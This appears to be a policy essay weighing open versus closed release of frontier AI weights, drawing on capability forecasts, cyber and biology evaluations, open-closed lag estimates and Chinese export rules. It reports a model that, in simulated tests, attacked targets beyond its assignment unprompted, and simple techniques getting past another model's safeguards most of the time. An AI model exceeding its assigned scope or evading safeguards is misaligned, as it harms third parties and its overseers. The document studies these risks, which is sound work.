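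In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) tracked citations to the papers that introduced engineered mice, because researchers who work with such a mouse normally cite its paper. They compared 130 mice that the agreements covered with about 2,000 that they did not, before and after the change. Citations for the newly opened mice rose by 30% relative to the others, with a rise of 22% in the first few years and 43% later. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while the increase among those who had was too small to distinguish from chance. The number of new topics rose by 26%, while the number of familiar ones did not rise.

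The biological figures probably overstate the loss from withholding any one AI model, because somebody who studies Huntington's disease needs one particular gene, while somebody who studies fine-tuning can usually work with a different model. On the other hand, Celera let everyone look at its data, and closed developers don't let everyone look at their weights. Neither study had to weigh the benefits of access against the risk of misuse, which was small for gene sequences and laboratory mice. A loss of 20 to 30% seems a reasonable guess for research that depends on frontier weights, such as the study of how the most capable models work inside, but it is likely too high for AI research as a whole.

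### Why an early stage might raise the cost

Restrictions could hold back progress more when research is at an early stage. More later work builds on early research, and nobody knows yet which approach will succeed, so it helps to have many people try different things.

Murray and colleagues draw on a theoretical model that makes the second point precise. In the model, a firm can order its scientists to take the most practical approach, but must pay them extra for giving up their freedom. This is worthwhile only if the chance of success, multiplied by the value of reaching the next stage, exceeds the extra pay a scientist would want for working on an approach he likes less. The next stage is worth little when a finished product is far off, so free research does better early on and directed research does better close to the product. Free researchers can try unlikely ideas only if the tools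 are cheap to get, which fits what happened with the mice.

The argument that AI development is still early supports open weights only if early research needs frontier models. LeCun thinks development is early because language models are the wrong method. If he is right, researchers looking for the right method will gain little from the weights of the best language model, and need computing power and published ideas instead. Development could also be early because language models are the right method but have a long way to go. In that case outsiders lose a lot without the weights, although capable models may also arrive sooner than LeCun expects.

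The effect of the period's length on the total loss depends on how the yearly loss changes. Suppose that outside researchers with full access would produce 100 useful results a year and that closure prevents 25 of them in the first year. If the loss stays at 25 a year, it totals 75 results over 3 years and 375 over 15, which is a quarter of the possible results in both cases. If the yearly loss grows by 10% a year because missing results delay later ones, the difference between the two periods is much larger. If the yearly loss halves each year because outsiders find substitutes, the length of the period hardly matters.

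| Yearly loss | Results lost in 3 years | Results lost in 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 25 | 75 | 375 |
| Starts at 25 and grows 10% a year | 83 | 794 |
| Starts at 25 and halves each year | 44 | 50 |

There is some evidence that the effect of restricting access grows over time. The benefit of opening access to the mice nearly doubled, and Stern and Murray found that when an inventor patents a discovery, the drop in citations to the scientific paper about it grows over the years. But the figure of 794 depends on nobody finding a way around the restriction for 15 years, which is hard to believe when open models usually catch up within months.

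For a single withheld model, the last row looks most realistic. Williams's evidence on genes suggests that the 50 lost results stay lost even after the yearly loss has faded. But laboratories keep building new models, so a policy of keeping the frontier closed starts a new loss with each one. Over many years the total would look more like the first row, perhaps with a smaller number than 25. The claim that a long development period makes closure more harmful is therefore right in the limited sense that the losses add up, but there is little reason to think they would grow explosively.

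### Who would pay for the next model?

These arguments assume that the frontier model already exists, but someone has to pay to develop it. Closed developers fund research from their sales, and a free version of the same model would take away some of their customers. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits a developer gets from opening a model cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers who do it must be counting on later benefits. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that if the makers of open models have relied on distillation from closed ones, as some closed firms claim, then the closed firms have been paying for much of the development of both.

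The biological cases do not settle this question. Celera's arrival seems to have sped up the public project, which moved its target from 2005 to 2003. Without the restriction, the whole genome might have come later, and Williams does not try to work out whether getting it earlier justified the restriction. She suggests that a lump-sum reward might have worked better, such as a public body buying Celera's rights and releasing the data. In the version of the mouse study that Murray and colleagues published in 2016, openness did not reduce the creation of new mice. But scientists who create mice are rewarded mostly with publications and grants, which they get whether or not others pay to use the mice, while a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model needs customers.

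The revenue argument for withholding weights is strongest for a developer's newest model and weakens as the model ages. Few people will pay for a two-year-old model when better ones are on sale, so publishing its weights would lose the developer few sales. Researchers could still do a lot with it, as they did with GPT-2.

### Could approved researchers have the weights?

A developer could also give access only to researchers it has vetted. Meta tried this on 24 February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers and officials. Björkegren notes that somebody had leaked them to the public by 3 March. It would be safer to keep the weights on the developer's machines and let researchers examine the model there. Miller and colleagues think developers could offer much more access of this kind than they do, but developers worry about exposing trade secrets.

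Vetting works best when people know in advance what they want to study. OpenAI's partners could test GPT-2 for misuse before the full model was public, and a similar arrangement could cover much of the safety research that needs a frontier model. It would help exploratory research less. The scientists who gained most when access to engineered mice opened up were newcomers with unfamiliar questions. Committees find such applicants hardest to judge, and many would never apply. Williams measured a loss even though Celera's terms for academics were fairly generous.

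### Is faster progress a benefit?

People who want AI to develop more slowly would welcome the loss of some of this work. The method for long texts that researchers demonstrated on GPT-2 made models faster to train, which helps frontier laboratories as well as everyone else. Compression lets a hospital run a model on cheap hardware, but it would also let a criminal run a dangerous one. On this view, the only real loss is safety research, and even that is hard to separate from the rest. One team in the study by Miller and colleagues built images that controlled a model's answers more than 80% of the time, a finding that is useful to both defenders and attackers.

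Withholding weights is a poor way to slow frontier AI development, because a laboratory's own researchers already have them and income from a closed model helps pay for the next one. Outside researchers lose access, including those who would have checked whether the laboratory's models are safe.

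## How soon are dangerous capabilities expected?

If research loses something every year that frontier weights stay private, the total loss depends on how many such years lie ahead. For releasing weights, the date that matters is when a model crosses the danger threshold for cyberattack or biological misuse. People often use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, but a model may cross that threshold long before AGI arrives.

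Concern about a specific ability, rather than general intelligence, has already led one developer to postpone releasing a model's weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abilities also advance at different speeds within one model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates the previous model level with a closed model from December 2025 in general ability, but with one from February 2026 in cyber ability.

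### What the forecasters are forecasting

People who expect a long development period can point to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The experts' median date for AGI is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting many kinds of events, is 2047. AGI here means AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance, so their answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

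Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, give much earlier dates. In July 2026 their forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". But a weakly general system only has to pass a few tests, including a version of the Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The criteria for the "first general AI system" are harder and include enough skill with robotics to assemble a model car from instructions.

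Other dates concern AI research alone. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder", a system that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, though that is a company's target and not a neutral forecast.

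Somebody could therefore believe in both 2028 and 2050 without contradiction. The date for "every occupation" depends on the one AI takes longest to master. Suppose there were only 20 occupations, and AI had an independent 90% chance of mastering each by 2035. The chance that it had mastered all 20 would be about 12%. The chances are actually linked, which makes the effect smaller, but a demanding definition still pushes the date back by years. Some of the gap is also real disagreement about the speed of progress, but nobody can tell how much, because the two groups answered different questions.

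None of these events marks the point at which releasing weights becomes dangerous. The automated coder comes closest, since it would be a large step towards AI that does AI research. We can infer very little from AGI forecasts about when AI will have dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks or biology.

Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026, from recent test results, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. People who follow AI closely and take its dangers seriously have underestimated it too. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The best outside estimate of that speedup at Anthropic in October was close to 2.

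Forecasts of harm, by contrast, have tended to be too pessimistic. GPT-2 is the oldest example, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may be the newest. In April 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Nathan Lambert, of Interconnects, replied in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had by then made similar abilities available to everyone and that little had changed. By the end of October he was less sure, for reasons discussed below, but no disaster of the kind Wiblin described had happened. AI may therefore reach a given level sooner than the experts expect, and the world may still cope better than the pessimists expect.

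### Cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' cyber ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a human expert would need. In December 2025 it reported that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 it had found that the newest models were ahead of the trend since 2024. AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

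In September 2026, The Next Web reported on AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, before its release and with OpenAI's cyber misuse filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra, without being asked, compromised targets outside its assignment by attacking software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done this in 6.3% of runs. The attacks took place in simulation, but the result shows a jump in ability and a worrying lack of restraint.

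OpenAI had by then classified Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. Roughly, this means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had released its first model at the level below, "High", only seven months earlier, and had applied that label as a precaution, without proof that the model could do everything the definition describes. Because such labels reflect both measured ability and a judgement about how careful to be, these two don't prove that ability rose by a whole level in seven months. But OpenAI did choose to restrict Astra's full abilities, despite a strong commercial incentive to sell them widely.

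GLM-5.3 is the important case here because people can download it, and a closed model's capabilities are only weak evidence of what downloadable models can do. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model. In those tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete *exploits* (programs that use a software flaw to attack a system) on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

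*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a public test of flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google Chrome. Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while its predecessor had never succeeded. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and chained them into an attack.

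Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it is fair to ask whether others found the same. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, went beyond benchmarks and tested the model on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes before they reach users, which gives attackers time to work out the flaws from the fixes. GLM-5.3 did this for six recent releases. With about $1,000 of computing power, it built a web page that could read the files of anyone who visited it. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but Firefox has 200 million users.

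The security firm Irregular got a less alarming result. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes 13 simulated attacks, each with many interdependent steps. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. GLM-5.3 seems close to the best closed models of the spring at writing an exploit but well behind them at carrying out a whole operation.

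Irregular also found that memorized code can inflate test scores. When it planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code the model had memorized in training played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that has memorized the correct code can spot the change without understanding much. In some of those runs, the memorized code only confirmed what the model had already found, so the score was probably too high but still had some value. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorized code too.

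#### The flaws of October 2026

Within weeks, a run of serious security incidents severely tested Lambert's claim that little had changed. The incidents became public between 16 and 23 October, and people in the industry started calling the month "Black October". The worst involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a server without a password.

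Researchers at the firm Calif found the flaws using OpenAI's models and a good deal of their own expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The security company Wiz found them independently, also with AI. Experts knew of some of the underlying weaknesses but had thought them too complex to exploit. A Wiz researcher said no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* adds that OpenAI and its partners spent two months preparing the response before the public announcement.

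The preparation helped, but not everywhere. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said there had been millions of attempted attacks, and the British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution. Far fewer attacks succeeded. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports one campaign that seized control of 24 firewalls in four countries, two of them belonging to an organisation linked to the US government. The investigators saw signs that the attackers had used AI tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

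Defenders found these flaws with closed models, so what happened in October isn't an example of harm from open weights. It may even be slight evidence against the idea that GLM-5.3 changed everything. Attackers had to adapt the PHP exploit to each new target, and Hacktron, which sells security services, found that frontier models could do this in hours while the open models it tried failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow.

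In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the whole industry must change how it works with software, at great expense. He adds that an exploit is only one step of an attack. Somebody using the Firefox exploit would still have to bring victims to the page and do something profitable with their files. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested models for cyber ability, takes a similar view in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*. People have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and it has never come, and he thinks AI has so far helped defenders more. But he also expects governments to train open-weight models such as GLM further and turn them into weapons, so tests of a model as downloaded may understate what it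 will eventually do.

The evidence largely refutes the claim that dangerous cyber capabilities are still a long way off. Models that can find and exploit serious flaws already exist, and one of them is free to download. The claim that releases add little risk is better supported, but whether it holds depends on the model. Another model as good as GLM-5.3 would give criminals almost nothing new. Publishing Astra would give them much more, because the gap between open models and the closed frontier now includes the ability to finish a complicated attack. Barry estimates that gap at about half a year in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

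### Biological misuse

Biology looks different because a person with perfect instructions still has to do the laboratory work. Models, including gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's tests, have scored close to human experts on written questions about such work, but only one randomised trial has tested whether models make beginners more capable in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use mid-2025 language models as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

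The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was large enough to rule out chance. Pooling the results suggests that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The trial is the best evidence for the claim that it is still early in biology, because it measures marginal risk by comparing AI with what people already have. But the models it tested were more than a year old by autumn 2026, and nobody has published a comparable trial of newer ones. The participants were also beginners, so the trial doesn't measure how much a trained biologist gains.

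Anthropic's own assessments are more recent and more worrying. Its safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons that might cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could help expert teams make new weapons worse than anything in the past. Anthropic treats its best models as having reached CB-1. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

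CB-1 and the trial seem to conflict, since the trial found no clear benefit for beginners. The difference in models could explain this, and so could caution, because a developer that waited for proof of CB-1 would have to wait for somebody to nearly succeed. Anthropic wrote the threshold itself, and no court or regulator checks its judgement, which could be wrong in either direction. A company has a reason to place CB-2 just above its model if it wants to sell the model, or to announce CB-1 early if it wants to appear responsible.

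This evidence makes it reasonable to think that present models don't let an ordinary person build a biological weapon, but it gives much weaker grounds for assuming that they don't help skilled people. A large trial with the models of 2026 would tell us more than another written exam. Until somebody runs one, the claim that models are still far from dangerous in biology depends on results from models that are no longer at the frontier. A mistake would probably do much more harm in biology than in software, where even the PHP flaws had a fix less than three months after researchers first exploited them.

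### Automated AI research

The third danger is AI that does AI research. The best-known measure of progress towards it is the *time horizon*, developed by the non-profit METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached 4 hours and 49 minutes. At a success rate of 80%, its horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

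METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* explains that on more recent models the doubling time is about 3.5 months, which means growth of about ten times a year instead of 3.3 times. Small changes of this kind produce very different dates. Suppose we ask when AI will manage a task that takes a person a month (160 working hours), and simply extend the line from Opus 4.5:

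| Success rate we insist on | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | late 2028 | spring 2027 |
| 80% | late 2030 | spring 2028 |

The dates span more than three years, although they come from one model and one method. The slow trend would have put the horizon at about 7.5 hours by April 2026, and the fast trend at about 12. METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which favours the faster trend.

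By then, though, the estimates were becoming unreliable. METR has few tasks that take a person longer than a day or two, so a model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable. For the same reason, the statistical range for Opus 4.5 had already run to more than 20 hours. Completing well-defined tasks with clear answers also differs from doing research, where much of the work is deciding what to try.

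The alternative, measuring how much faster people work with AI, has also become difficult. METR (2026) ran experiments in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Developers began leaving out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, which distorted the comparison. One said that working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

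#### Inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

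METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and the poll result needn't conflict with the lower figure. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of their work but didn't speed up the other half, which might include waiting for a long training run to finish, they would be only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

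The estimate of a doubling may exaggerate the real improvement because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The evidence came from unreleased models, and Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. But someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could miss the acceleration entirely, so forecasts based on public information may be months too late.

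METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly designed questions. The case illustrates a problem with self-assessment, because Anthropic decided what to measure and then measured it poorly.

The same objection now applies to the threshold in Anthropic's policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the policy and the November report, Anthropic appears to have crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings but left that question for a report he promised in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

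METR found that AI mostly assists human researchers and cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. AI therefore can't yet improve itself without people, and those who say it is still early are right in that sense. But METR saw no major obstacle to further progress within a year, though it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the study. This makes it hard to defend a plan that relies on ten uneventful years.

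Weights matter less for this danger than for cyberattacks because, as danielms pointed out, most people who download a model lack the computing power for such research. A rival company or a government has it. McCandlish gave a related reason for the redactions: explaining what drives the acceleration would show others how to go faster. The concern here is the few who could use the weights at scale, and they could also benefit from published methods.

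Faster research affects the other dates too. If a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen was six years away at Anthropic's old pace, it would be three years away at twice that pace. This assumes that ability in biology grows along with scores on tests that are easy to check, and laboratory experiments won't run twice as fast just because programmers work twice as fast. But forecasters who set their dates in 2025 assumed a pace of research that is probably already out of date, at least at one leading company.

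## How much time does withholding buy, and for whom?

Keeping a model's weights private delays free access to its capabilities only until someone else publishes an equally good model. Most estimates of this delay start from the *open-closed lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available, judged by an index that combines many tests, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. Their standard was generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted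 an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler method and a different index. For each open model, it counts the days between the first publicly available closed model with the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag, while Epoch AI's average includes the wait for the next open release.

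AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the main estimate for cyberattacks, finds that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or breaking a cipher, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier.

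AISI warns against extending this figure to other capabilities. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability but only four in cyber ability. A month later, Kimi K3 was further behind in cyber ability than in general ability.

| Source | Ability | Period or model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
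| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months on release |
| AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch AI's general lag grew slightly and AISI's cyber lag shrank, but Barry's later cyber estimate uses a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Some newer results suggest the gap is very narrow. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports a test in which the company Vals had models attack simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek open model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for a cyber model that OpenAI gives only to trusted partners. To convert that eight-point difference into months,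 we would need to know when an earlier closed model scored 73%.

The true lag is probably longer than the lag measured on public tests. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though the companies that host open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Laboratories also have models they haven't released, so a lag counted from public release leaves out the months when only the developer had the capability.

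A constant lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability when progress speeds up. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, a model with a four-month lead can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as a model without that lead. If the length doubles every 3.5 months, the same lead means tasks 2.2 times as long.

### How close Kimi K3 came

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington because it seemed to have nearly caught up with the closed frontier. Moonshot put it online on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Raschka finds that it was 95 days behind when the weights came out, so it matched the closed frontier of late April. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of work by the research firm RedMonk, likewise places it level with GPT-5.5 and below the newest American models. The model is too large for most people to run at home, but companies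 can host it, and it costs about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8.

Kimi K3 was much further behind the leading American models in cyber ability. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested it on ExploitBench, which requires a model to work through the stages of an attack on each of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models, tested with their filters off, reached it for an average of 20 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the 32-step network attack, in which it averaged 17 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

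How much of K3's ability Moonshot developed itself is in dispute. Within a week of K3's debut, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission, and Axios reported that officials had considered sanctions. Those accusations were against a group of companies, so they don't establish how Moonshot trained K3. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, claims that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

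The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was so uneven. A model trained on another model's answers most easily learns the skills those answers show, and American models often refuse to write exploits. If so, the refusals slow the spread of dangerous skills to other models as well as direct misuse. But they didn't slow that spread for long, because GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August, could write working exploits for Firefox flaws.

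### Ways around a closed model

Distillation needs access to the closed model's answers, so a developer can make it harder by watching for customers who collect them in bulk, or by not selling the model. Neither step stops a rival from training an equally good model independently. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, after Mythos Preview. AISI concluded that the jump in cyber ability was not limited to one company's models.

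OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 closed too, so criminals still had to get past its safeguards. But OpenAI made the capability available to anyone who could do that, and gave other developers another model to learn from.

Theft could remove the lag, but only for the thief. A government that stole a frontier model would probably keep it to itself, so closure could fail against that government and still delay ordinary criminals. Anthropic appears to take the risk seriously. Tech Trenches reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, but adds that nobody outside can check this. It also says an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows that restricting a model to approved users can fail.

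Someone else can also publish an equivalent model, and this matters most for the general public. A company in Beijing can do so even if a laboratory in San Francisco keeps out distillers and thieves.

### The lag limits both sides of the argument

Suppose a laboratory finishes a dangerous model in January and a rival will publish an equal one in May. If the laboratory keeps its model closed, criminals and outside researchers both wait four months. Because the wait is the same for both, it is hard to argue, as opponents of closure sometimes do, that closure is futile because Chinese developers will publish an equivalent anyway and also that it does enormous damage to research. Supporters make the opposite mistake if they promise years of protection while telling researchers that a good open model will arrive soon.

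The loss from closing one model is then fairly modest. If closure prevents a quarter of the research that depends on frontier weights, four months of closure sets that research back by about one month. The loss recurs with each new model, so outsiders always work with models a few months old.

An attacker can use any model that works, but a researcher studying how Claude recognises a test needs Claude's weights and can't use Kimi's instead. Once an equally capable open model is out, keeping the older model closed no longer provides most of the protection it did, but it still prevents some research. This is a good reason to publish the weights of closed models that open ones have overtaken.

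Closure may also have a larger effect than the lag suggests. If the leading laboratories published their best weights, their rivals could start from those weights, and the next generation of open models would arrive sooner.

A rule that bound more developers would lengthen the lag but increase the losses. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. If Chinese companies stopped publishing new models and nobody took their place, the lag would grow from about three months to about six. A rule that also bound Amazon and everyone else might stretch it to years, because only thieves and organisations able to train a frontier model would then have one. Defenders would have those years to prepare. Assuming the same loss of a quarter, research that needs frontier weights would lose nine months of work in three years.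 Businesses would lose the free models whose competition keeps closed models cheaper.

### Would China agree to a rule?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule that didn't cover China would achieve little. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks the United States is poorly placed to propose joint rules for open weights while it has no frontier open-weight models. America would give up nothing under such a proposal, which could look like a pretext for crippling China's AI industry. He wants Washington to fund strong, safe American open models, partly so that each side would have something to give up.

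China has good reasons to allow open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that open models spread Chinese technology around the world and help start-ups attract investors and staff. Chinese companies are also short of chips, which makes it hard to serve millions of users while training the next model. Letting others host the model eases that problem. Open release also undercuts American companies' high prices.

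In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" but also for keeping AI secure and controllable, and the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. Webster thinks some listeners misread the speech as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to a crackdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state already watches its internet closely.

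Three months later, on 16 October, the government moved some way towards control by proposing to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives the thresholds for models as 10^26 computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Kimi K3 as a model large enough to qualify. But the draft would simplify procedures for open-source AI, through measures such as automatic licensing, so the government could approve every release as before.

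The proposal was open for comment until 15 November, but one part applied immediately. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which no earlier revision of the list required, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). ChinaTalk thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads it as a signal from Beijing that it can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

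Several companies have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. One of those models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the shortest lag in general ability, but the reduction may make its cyber lag much longer. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approval to release a model's weights, which approval for its online service used to cover. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

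This makes an agreement easier to imagine than it was in July, but export controls serve purposes other than safety. They could keep Chinese weights away from foreigners while Chinese companies and the state continued to use them. That would do nothing about Amodei's main fear, that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful AI.

### Mythos Preview and the defenders

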